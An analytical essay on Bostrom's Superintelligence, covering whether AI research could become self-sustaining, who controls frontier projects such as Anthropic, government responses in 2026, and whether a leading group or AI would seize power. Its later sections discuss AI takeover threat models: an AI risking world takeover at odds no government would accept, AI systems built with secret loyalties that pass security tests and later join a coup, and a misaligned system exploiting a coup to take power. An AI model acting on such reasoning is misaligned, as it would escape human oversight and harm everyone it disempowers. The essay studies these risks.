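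Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many tests. They put the last quantity, the gain in capability from greater algorithmic efficiency, at about 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The product therefore exceeds one only if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents, programs that write and test software largely by themselves.

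With those numbers, the product is about 0.6, so a 10% gain in efficiency would bring a further gain of about 6%, then about 3.5%, and so on toward zero. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though they find plenty of evidence that the 9% is rising.

The calculation is rough, as they say, and small changes in the inputs could reverse its conclusion. They list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counted over the whole process of building a model, grows tenfold a year. If that figure replaced the threefold one, the threshold would drop from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If instead research effort had been growing fourfold a year, the threshold would rise to about 19%. Research effort may well be growing faster than they assumed. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding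 had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Most of the evidence about productivity comes from people who use or sell the systems. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a gain of about four times for its own staff when it described its Claude Mythos Preview model. It also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. Lines of code are a particularly poor measure, because an engineer can add a lot of code without discovering anything.

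### Would the acceleration stay inside one project?

Even a self-sustaining acceleration need not give one project a decisive strategic advantage. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. AI might become extremely good at optimising its own software, where results are easy to check, but improve far less at tasks that require scarce real-world data. In that case, the leader's research would advance much faster than its power over other people, which is close to what Davis suspected.

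They also describe a "growth spurt", which gives Hanson's point about modules a mathematical form. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed none, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI began to help with the other step too. A shortage of chips for experiments could have the same effect.

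A more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more computing, which produces a better model. Hanson said that a project that hid its best system would give up some of that revenue. A rival that sold its system could use the proceeds to catch up. Investors or a government could cover the loss for a time. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" in this way, and pointed out that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

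Several developments would therefore support Bostrom's view. One is that a company stops releasing its strongest models and uses them only for its own research, while the gap between those models and the ones on sale grows. This would be stronger evidence if the company also did a large share of the world's AI research, since its lead in time would then shrink less. A measured gain in research productivity well above the 15% threshold would also support his view, if it lasted.

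Christiano and Hanson would have the better case if rivals kept matching each new model within months, even when its developer did not reveal its methods, and if research slowed whenever computing power ran short. The same would be true if companies continued to sell their best systems because they needed the revenue.

Short leads today cannot settle whether one project could pull far ahead, because a one-month lead may matter very little now and a great deal later. When ability doubles every 18 months, a project one month ahead is only about 4% more capable than its follower. Under the second equation in Box 4, a one-month lead eventually makes the leader forty times as capable. Nobody knows whether AI will ever follow that equation, and the estimate of 0.6 suggests that it does not yet. But leads would be about as short during the slow part of the curve whether or not a steep part followed.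 Comparisons of public models also miss unreleased systems, where a decisive lead would probably appear first.

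## How few people could control the winning project

If one project gained a decisive strategic advantage, the number of people with a say in what happened next would depend on who directed it. On pages 78 and 79, Bostrom measures the size of a winning project by "how many people's desires would be controlling its design", not by its staff or budget. By this measure, a project with 100,000 employees is tiny if one person sets its aims, while a project with one employee is enormous if that employee carries out the wishes of all humanity.

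### Builders and deciders

Bostrom illustrates the difference with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. The scientists and engineers who designed the bomb answered to the military, which answered to the government, which answered to the voters. Bostrom estimates that those voters were about a tenth of the world's adults (p. 84), so by his measure the project was far larger than its workforce.

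That count is generous, because American voters did not know the project existed until their government dropped the bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945. They could punish or reward the government afterwards, but they had no direct say in whether, how or when to build the weapon. The president and a small circle of officials and officers made those decisions.

The long chain of command still limited what the bomb's builders could do for themselves. In the reading group on chapter 5, a participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs. Grace replied that the country might have managed it, but that any small group involved would have found it hard. The physicists at Los Alamos knew how to make a bomb, but they also needed factories, aircraft and crews, which the state controlled. A group with a superintelligence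 might need far fewer helpers, because the system could do much of the work itself.

On page 253, Bostrom imagines the opposite case, a project that employs a single scientist but is sponsored by all of humanity, represented by the United Nations General Assembly. His point is that a collaboration can be broad with few researchers, as long as many people have a say in the project's aims.

The number of people in control again depends on the institution. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its population, and some of the governments casting those votes never won a free election. The lone scientist would also have a great deal of practical power, because few delegates could tell from the code whether the scientist had ignored the Assembly's instructions.

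### When a small team could succeed

Some routes to superintelligence would need a large organisation. Bostrom expects whole brain emulation to require many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. Biological enhancement and brain–computer interfaces would take so many inventions and tests that only an industry or a national programme could manage them. Making organisations and networks more intelligent would require effort from much of the world economy.

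Bostrom finds AI harder to judge, and does not rule out a lone hacker building the winning system. Scientists around the world might spend decades working out most of the necessary ideas, and one person or a small group might then find the last one and put everything together. This is more likely if researchers have published most of the earlier work or released it as open source software.

On page 83 Bostrom says that the size of the project needed also depends on the design. A system with many parts that engineers must adjust to one another and then fill with hand-written knowledge would probably need a large project. A simple system that depended only on getting a few basic principles right might be within reach of a small team.

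The leading systems of the 2020s fit neither description. Their basic design is public and fairly simple, and many university groups have built small versions. But developers have made the leading systems much more capable largely by training them with more computing power, which has made them very expensive despite their simple design. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raised $141.1 billion in its first six years, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. It spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

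Estimates of what Anthropic has promised to spend vary widely, probably because they cover different contracts. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put its computing and infrastructure leases at $417 billion. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites reports of at least $518 billion over the coming decade, about 80% of which the company cannot cancel. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Even the lowest figure is more than ten times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project.

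A lone hacker therefore looks less likely to win than one did in 2014. A small group could still add a new idea to a published or stolen model that somebody else had paid to train. But if the idea got out, a large company could use it on far more hardware. The hacker would also be at a disadvantage after the crossover, because a developer with more computers could run more copies of the system to work on improvements. The hacker's best hope would be an idea that made computing power much less important.

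### Seven founders and five trustees

Nobody can pay for frontier AI alone, but this doesn't guarantee that many people will have a say, because investors can supply the money without getting control. Anthropic is the best-documented example. In October 2026 it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. It plans to have five classes of shares.

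| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors, including the founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds a single share | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
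| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Only class A and class N shares give their holders a share of the company's wealth. Anthropic created the Trust to help balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and it intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. The founders use their shares to elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose, so seven founders and at most five trustees would choose the whole board.

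Anthropic's seven founders have one vote each on how to use their special share, so four of them can decide, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share disappears once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days. Under these rules, if four founders left, two of the remaining three could direct a majority of the general vote.

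The founders hold their power without owning most of the company. They have about 240 million ordinary shares each, and Lichtenberg reports that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the total, so the seven together own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, and could give away 98% without losing their say over the special share. The company warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

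The Trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October. Lichtenberg lists the four sitting trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not a body for AI safety. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust if they act together. If he is right, the trustees can restrain the founders only while much of the staff agrees with the Trust or stays out of the dispute.

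Investors accept such terms because they want the shares. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4 points.

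Other leading developers also have few people in control. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, and in 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together still held a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company. A non-profit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI.

The people who build a system can have an informal veto over those who formally control it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the board had agreed to take him back.

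Staff have that veto only while the company needs them. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their successors. If any company succeeded at this, its leaders could do without many of their engineers, and a threat to resign would carry much less weight. After the crossover, a project could therefore keep growing while fewer people could obstruct its leaders.

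### What governments were supposed to do

On page 84, Bostrom writes that a government would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that it thought close to a takeoff. A powerful state might also acquire foreign projects through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or military conquest. A state that could not acquire a project might destroy it, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. If international institutions were strong enough by then, they might take control instead.

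Officials would first have to notice the project. In 2014 Bostrom saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking hard for promising AI projects, though he adds in an endnote that they might conceal such a search. He expected them to start looking once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be imminent.

The agencies' job would be easier if they only wanted to keep track of the leader, because they might only need to watch the few best-funded projects. To stop all unauthorised work, they would have to watch many small groups and individuals, who would need only a personal computer, or pen and paper for some of the theory. Even so, Bostrom thought the agencies could identify most of the capable people from their publications, degrees, conference talks and online posts. A project that was secret from the start would be harder to find, because it could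 pose as an ordinary software business, and only skilled people reading its code closely could tell the difference.

On page 85 Bostrom lists reasons why governments might still miss it. Some AI breakthroughs are hard to forecast. Officials and respected scientists might avoid the subject if it became too entangled with politics, religion or a discredited figure, and industry groups might lobby to protect a profitable business.

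Political leaders might also ignore good advice. The physicist Leó Szilárd had to get Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign the letter that led President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb. Bostrom writes that Roosevelt still doubted the project after it had reached its full size.

### What governments have done so far

The leading projects have been easier to track than Bostrom feared, because they need so much money. A company that wants to raise $100 billion has to tell the public a good deal about itself, and Anthropic's prospectus is 400 pages long. But investors learn more about the company's finances than about what its unreleased systems can do.

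In October 2026 President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Under its charter, it must review the risks of AI and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents. It has 120 days to report and is not a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains. The United States has put its intelligence chief in charge of AI policy but has not taken over an AI project.

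It has demanded little of the companies. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a commitment at the White House to police themselves. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

Nationalisation is at least debated publicly. In June Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) also reports a proposal for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Adam Thierer argued against any such control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that people call for central management whenever a powerful new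 technology appears. In late October the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs should not own AI, which he compared to a weapon of mass destruction.

Buying a stake would not by itself give the government control. If it bought Anthropic's Class A shares, it would join the other investors in the 49.9% and gain a share of the profits, but the founders and trustees would still choose the board.

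Bostrom was partly right that political controversy might lead governments to hold back. Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

Bostrom expected industry to play down the danger, but in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called their own models dangerous and asked for regulation. Analysts told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want public favour and a hand in writing the rules. Bostrom comes closer to this in an endnote, where he says some researchers may welcome a little public alarm because it makes their work look important. He expected them to change their attitude once they feared regulation, but these two companies have so far asked for it.

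Bostrom says less about the possibility that a government might see powerful AI coming and still prefer to leave it to private companies. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An official who thinks this way may worry that a government takeover would slow the companies down.

None of this refutes Bostrom's expectation, which concerns a project that officials believe is close to a takeoff. No government has publicly reached that conclusion about any laboratory. Christiano's warning that a dominant firm could lose its assets to the state also concerns a later stage. Still, the few people who control a project might make a lot of progress before any government acted, and after a fast takeoff it would be too late for one to intervene.

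The American government seems to expect foreign interference. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own. Its purposes include protecting American AI technology and preventing its misuse by foreign states and criminal organisations, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force is evidence of what officials fear, but it is little evidence of how often foreign states succeed.

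### Why countries rarely build together

A joint international project would let many more people shape a superintelligence's aims. Bostrom thinks a well-funded one would have a good chance of finishing first, especially if every rival had to stay small and hidden. Countries have worked together on the International Space Station, the Large Hadron Collider and the Human Genome Project, but mainly to share the cost.

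Military secrets are harder to share. Bostrom writes on page 86 that a country might stay out of a joint project because it believes it could succeed alone, or because it fears that its partners would pass the shared discoveries to secret projects at home.

Bostrom's main example is the Reykjavík summit of 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted steep cuts in nuclear weapons but objected to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned defence against missiles. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. Bostrom points out that it made no difference whether Reagan was sincere.

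Even allies keep some secrets from each other. During the Second World War the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, also an ally. Britain passed some of its intelligence to the Soviet Union without revealing that it had broken the German Enigma cipher. In 1941 Britain warned Stalin of the German invasion but did not explain how it knew, which was partly why he did not believe the warning.

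Britain shared the secret with the United States, but an American naval code-breaking unit apparently ignored an invitation to learn the British methods in full. The unit did not tell its superiors about the offer, so American leaders thought Britain was withholding information. Bostrom concludes that countries may need to build a close and trusting relationship before they can share a technology this important.

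Bostrom suggests on page 253 that scientists on a joint project might have to live in isolation for security, with a single vetted channel to the outside world. Most citizens of the sponsoring countries could then learn almost nothing about the work until it was finished. The few officials who controlled that channel might in practice control the project, even if it formally had billions of sponsors.

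In late 2026 no such project exists between the two leading AI powers. Axios reported that on 25 September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. Four days later, according to Cybernews, Trump said he did not want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing the technology. Talks about incidents could build some of the trust that Bostrom thought necessary, but they give neither country a say in the other's laboratories.

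Private investors have so far been willing to pay for AI, so governments lack the motive to share costs that brought countries together on the space station and in most of Bostrom's successful examples.

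## Whether people with such an advantage would take power

On pages 87 to 90, Bostrom asks whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton. He concludes that superintelligence makes this more likely than it was for earlier powers. Much of his argument concerns AI systems that act for themselves, but he begins with the United States when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

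### Four years alone with the bomb

Bostrom compares a project that has a decisive strategic advantage to the United States after 1945, though he calls the two cases only vaguely analogous. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years and for some time afterwards, or could at least have gained one.

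In theory, the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to create a singleton by force or by agreement. It could have built as many bombs as possible, threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme, and carried out the threat if necessary. Or it could have traded its monopoly for a strong international government. Bostrom imagines a United Nations without vetoes that held the world's only nuclear weapons and had a mandate to stop any country from building its own.

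People at the time proposed both launching and threatening a first strike. Bostrom names two well-known supporters, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had long been active in anti-war movements, and the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to create game theory and to shape American nuclear strategy.

In an endnote on page 277, Bostrom is more careful about both men. For a few years, Russell seems to have favoured threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. Later he campaigned for all sides to disarm. Von Neumann reportedly thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable, and said that if others proposed to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Bostrom takes the remark from a source published in 1957, the year von Neumann died. He adds that von Neumann may have said it to impress anti-communist hawks,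 and that nobody can know whether he would have ordered an attack.

The American government proposed a version of the milder approach, the Baruch plan, in 1946. It would have put nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium under an international agency linked to the United Nations. The United States would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and the permanent members of the Security Council their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that a great power that broke the agreement could not block its own punishment.

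Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies would have been a minority in both the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Cold War and a dangerous arms race followed. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* (2014), Grace's notes on chapter 6, pointed out that the Soviet Union refused before it had a bomb. It preferred three more years of American monopoly to joining a body where it expected to be outvoted. A country losing a race to build superintelligence might turn down a similar offer for the same reason.

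How much the episode reveals about restraint depends on whether the United States could have won. It had only about ten atomic bombs in 1946, and no missiles to carry them. In the discussion of Grace's notes on chapter 5, a participant called Lumifer argued that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942. Lumifer added that such an attack might have given it a reason to overrun the rest of Europe. Another participant replied that the Americans would not have attacked even for a 50% chance of dominating the world, if they had a 50% chance of being destroyed.

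The United States had no decisive advantage to give up, according to Lumifer, or was unwilling to gamble, according to the reply. Either way, one democracy passed up a conquest that would have been bloody and uncertain, which is weak evidence about what a government would do if conquest were easy and safe.

### Five reasons to hold back

On page 88 Bostrom lists five things that might stop a human organisation from using its advantage: a limited appetite for resources, decision rules that do not aim at the best possible result, uncertainty, trouble holding the group together, and cost. He then asks whether each would also stop a superintelligent AI acting for itself.

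People with a limited appetite for something value each extra unit less than the one before. Bostrom's examples are a person who will not bet everything she owns on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and a state that will not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, since 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.1 × 10 = 1. An agent that valued every unit equally would be indifferent to both bets and would accept them at slightly better odds.

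Economists often model a limited appetite for resources by taking the square root of what a person has. Someone with that appetite would risk everything to double their wealth only if the chance of success were at least about 71%, or about 32% for a tenfold gain. Suppose a state with a quarter of the world's resources could try to conquer the rest, but would lose everything if it failed. It would attack at any chance of success above 25% if it valued every unit of resources equally, but only above 50% under the square-root rule. An AI need not have a limited appetite, so it might try to take over the world at odds that no government would accept.

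Many people do not seek the best possible result. Some stop when they have enough, which economists call satisficing, and some refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. Bostrom adds that people often seem to act out an identity or a social role. For example, a general who sees himself as a servant of the constitution may never seriously consider a coup. An artificial agent need not behave in any of these ways.

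Uncertainty restrains people most when an action is irreversible, breaks a norm and has no precedent. Even successful revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised. Bostrom thinks uncertainty reinforces caution and limited appetites, because people who already have plenty have little reason to risk it on a plan that may go wrong in unforeseeable ways. A superintelligence might see the likely results more clearly and so hesitate less.

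The part of Bostrom's argument that applies most directly to people concerns the harm and expense of taking power. He thinks the United States might have given up relatively little by handing its nuclear weapons to a stronger United Nations. Conquering the world by nuclear war would have meant an almost unthinkable loss of life, expense and moral wrong, even while no other country had the bomb. But he also imagines a nation so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost no damage to buildings or the environment. He writes that a first strike would then be "a lot more tempting", and this would be true for a government as well as for an AI.

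### A hundred conspirators

People who plan to seize power must worry about one another as well as about spies. On page 89 Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred people, sixty of whom take power and exclude the rest. He asks what would then stop thirty-five of the sixty from excluding the other twenty-five, and perhaps twenty of the thirty-five from excluding the other fifteen.

If those in power always divide the benefits equally, the winners' shares grow at each step.

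| Step | People in power | People just excluded | Share of each person in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plot | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| First seizure | 60 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Second seizure | 35 | 25 | 2.9% |
| Third seizure | 20 | 15 | 5% |

Those who survive all three steps end up with five times what they had. But if nobody knows at the start who the survivors will be, each member has only a one-in-five chance of being among them. A one-in-five chance of 5% is worth 1% on average, which is what everybody already had. With the danger and the damage from the fighting included, all hundred can expect to be worse off. Bostrom concludes that each of them might have good reason to uphold the existing rules.

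Fear of a purge does not always protect the rules, however. Suppose all members are equally powerful, any majority can expel the rest, and everybody thinks ahead. In a group of two, both members are safe because neither is a majority. In a group of three, two members can expel the third and then be safe from each other. In a group of four, everyone is safe, because it would take three members to expel the fourth, and two of those three would then expel the other, so whoever expects to be next has no reason to help.

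The same reasoning makes groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 safe, and every size in between unsafe. Bostrom's 60 conspirators would be right to distrust one another, since 32 of them could expel the other 28 and then be safe themselves. But 64 conspirators could take power from the other 36 and keep it. Members of real groups are never so evenly matched, and plotters cannot count their supporters this exactly. So most of the protection in Bostrom's example comes from members not knowing where the purges would end.

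An AI that is a single agent has no members who could turn on one another, so Bostrom thinks this problem would not restrain it.

### People with an obedient AI

Bostrom compares human groups with an AI that pursues its own goals. He mentions the case in between, where people command an obedient AI, only in an endnote and a few scattered remarks. The last column of the table works out what his reasons would imply for that case, which he does not do in the book.

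| Reason to hold back | An AI acting for itself (Bostrom) | People with an obedient AI (own analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited appetite | May be missing | Remains for many people, but weaker in those who care about rank |
| Rules other than maximising | Need not apply | Remains, but only the commanders' scruples count |
| Uncertainty | Weaker, because the AI sees the results more clearly | Weaker if the commanders trust the AI's advice |
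| Holding the group together | Does not arise in a single agent | Disappears if one person commands, remains if several do |
| Cost | Small if the lead is large enough | Small if the lead is large enough |

How much they would want is the hardest of these to predict. Bostrom estimates (p. 250) that the observable universe, if it is as uninhabited as it looks, has more than one vacant galaxy for every living person. He thinks most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. A ruler who felt that way could share almost everything and lose very little that they value.

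Bostrom gives two reasons why people might keep wanting more wealth. Many people care about rank, and no amount of wealth would let everybody be the richest. Wealth might also buy new things. A billionaire today does not live a thousand times as long as a millionaire, but a mind that ran on a computer could buy a thousand times as much computing power and experience a life a thousand times as long. Unlimited greed would then make more sense than it does now. Bostrom thinks most people would still be cautious, and would choose 2,000 extra years for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000.

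Scruples would restrain the people in command, but fewer other people would be in a position to refuse. A president who orders a coup today needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out, and any of them may refuse.

On page 179 Bostrom describes how a state might choose the motives of digital minds so that its police, army, intelligence service and civil servants were all loyal. He quotes Carl Shulman, a researcher who imagined a government copying one carefully tested brain emulation billions of times, so that a copy could watch every resident. After a short period of work, a fresh copy from the same original would replace each one, so that none had time to change its mind. Bostrom thinks this would mainly consolidate power and perhaps concentrate it among fewer people.

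On page 177 Bostrom considers a world that already has superintelligence and then makes a second great breakthrough. Its leaders could reduce their uncertainty by consulting a superintelligence about their options, so he suggests they would be more likely to use a decisive advantage than leaders in the first transition. An attack might also be less dangerous for them. Unlike leaders with ordinary bodies, leaders with digital minds could restore their dead from backups even if an enemy destroyed nine-tenths of them.

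Whether the commanders would turn on one another depends on how they share control. If the system obeyed one person, a plot among his colleagues would probably fail. If it obeyed several, they would have the same worries as the hundred conspirators, as Bostrom accepts in endnote 36. He adds that by then people might have new ways to bind themselves to an agreement. For instance, they could build the system to reject any order to exclude one of them.

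Fear might also push reluctant people into taking power. On page 249 Bostrom describes two nations racing to build the first superintelligence. The nation that is behind may attack in desperation, and the leader may attack first because it expects this. A group with no wish to rule might likewise take control because it trusted itself more than whoever was likely to succeed next. A short lead would add to the pressure. The United States had four years to think about its nuclear monopoly, while a project with a lead of one month might have to decide before its members had settled their doubts.

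### Replacing the helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the need for helpers has long protected societies from small groups that want to seize power. Even a dictator depends on people who could refuse to obey. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, one person or a very small group might carry out a coup, even in an established democracy.

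They describe three ways this might happen. Heads of government or military commanders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then use, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons until the group was strong enough to take over.

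Davidson and his colleagues assume much less than Bostrom does. A coup can succeed in one country without any lead over the rest of the world, so their argument would apply even if Christiano and Hanson were right that no single project could outrun all the others. Their conclusion is also weaker than Bostrom's, because a group that had taken over one country would still face other countries. Such a coup would lead to a singleton only if the country already had a decisive strategic advantage or later gained one.

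Their proposals are meant to restore the protection that human helpers used to provide. They want AI companies to make and enforce rules against using their systems for coups, check the systems for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest ones with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. If the rules worked, a system would refuse an illegal order as a conscientious officer might, and the last column of the table would no longer apply. But someone other than the people the rules are meant to restrain would have to help write them.

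One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them. They could not easily use people to monitor it, because most people would oppose the coup. An attempted coup would therefore make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

The commenter was responding to the idea that a possible human coup would reduce the chance of an AI takeover and the chance of no takeover in the same proportion. If those chances were 20% and 80%, for example, a 10% chance of a human coup would lower them to 18% and 72%. The commenter thinks the chance of no takeover would fall by more than this, and the chance of an AI takeover by less. But the commenter also thinks a successful human coup would be some evidence that the AI system was aligned, because it had handed power to the person who gave the orders.

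Anyone planning a coup who suspects that the AI system might not hand over power has a strong reason to wait. The danger is greatest with plotters who are overconfident about their control of the system.

### A takeover without bloodshed

Bostrom thinks a decent group could be willing to take power. On page 89 he imagines a nation with such advanced technology that it can persuade most people in other countries to lay down their arms voluntarily, through an extremely effective advertising and propaganda campaign for global unity. If the nation did this to benefit everybody, and replaced national rivalries and arms races with a fair, representative and effective world government, then "it is not clear that there would be even a cogent moral objection", he writes.

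One objection to Bostrom's example is that a campaign designed by a superintelligence might persuade people of almost anything, so their agreement would not show that they had judged the plan to be good. Such a campaign could win support for an unfair government just as well, and the people it persuaded would have no way to tell the difference. The example depends on good intentions, which outsiders cannot check. The objection would be weaker if the new government let people vote on whether to keep it after the campaign ended, and accepted the result.

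Bostrom allows in endnote 22, as in his 2005 essay, that a singleton could be oppressive or could limit itself to enforcing a few rules. When a participant in Grace's reading group assumed that an AI forming a singleton must be egoistic, Sebastian Hagen, another participant, replied that an agent might want final control only to make sure that nobody commits murder or destroys society.

The other participant then asked whether people would accept such an AI waging war on a secret project to build a dangerous rival. Hagen answered that it would sabotage the project or contain the resulting system, which would be closer to police work than to war. To stop every dangerous project, even a restrained singleton would need the power to find and disable one anywhere in the world, and a tyrant would want the same power. Shulman likewise acknowledged that a government could use his loyal copies to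 enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

### Wars, races and subsistence wages

Bostrom still takes the idea of a good singleton seriously because he expects a world of many rival powers to have severe problems of its own. One, which he discusses in chapter 11, is population growth. For most of history, human numbers grew until most people could barely feed themselves, a pattern named after the economist Thomas Malthus. Modern economies have escaped it by growing faster than their populations. Digital minds might bring it back, since a population of programs could double in minutes and soon use up all available computers.

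Wages would then fall to the cost of running a digital worker. Even a law guaranteeing higher pay might not help, because investors could copy workers who were willing to give their surplus back to their employers (p. 167). Such competition might also eliminate activities such as music, humour and play, which Bostrom called hobbies in 2002, and perhaps even consciousness.

A world government could limit copying, and rival powers could in principle agree to do the same. On pages 180 to 184, Bostrom considers what might prevent such an agreement. A treaty needs inspectors, who can miss violations. An official might order illegal work, tell her staff to conceal it even from her, have her memory of the order erased, and then pass a lie detector test. A treaty may also need an agency strong enough to punish a great power, and Bostrom points out that such an agency would in effect be a singleton.

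Finally, the parties have to agree on how to divide the gains. Two people who could earn a dollar together will earn nothing if each insists on sixty cents. Bostrom thinks advanced machines might make bargaining harder, because the first to commit itself irrevocably could demand 99% of the gains, leaving the others to choose between 1% and nothing.

These dangers lead Bostrom to a trade-off on page 241. A faster takeoff leaves less time to correct mistakes, but it makes a singleton more likely. He writes that if a singleton is important enough for preventing disasters afterwards, it might be worth accepting more risk during the takeoff itself, though he does not say that it is. On page 252 he says that more cooperation after the takeoff seems desirable in general, since it would make wars, technology races and Malthusian poverty less likely.

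On the same page he describes a singleton as, "by definition", a highly collaborative social order. This is true only in the sense that a singleton has no independent rivals and so can solve global coordination problems. By that standard, a dictatorship that nobody can resist is as collaborative as a world democracy, so the label gives no reason to expect that people would live well under a singleton. Bostrom also allows for an intermediate case, in which nations build a superintelligence together but refuse to let the project become a world government. He suggests that they would keep their independence only if they could foresee that doing so would not end in catastrophe.

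### Tyranny without an end

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the remedy could be worse than the problem it is meant to solve. He wrote "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In a 2005 Econlib post about his draft, Caplan wrote that the best thing one could say about totalitarian regimes was that the main ones had not lasted long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

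In a second post, on Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted the chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He presented this as a guess about a complicated question. He also warned that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. In the chapter, he suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

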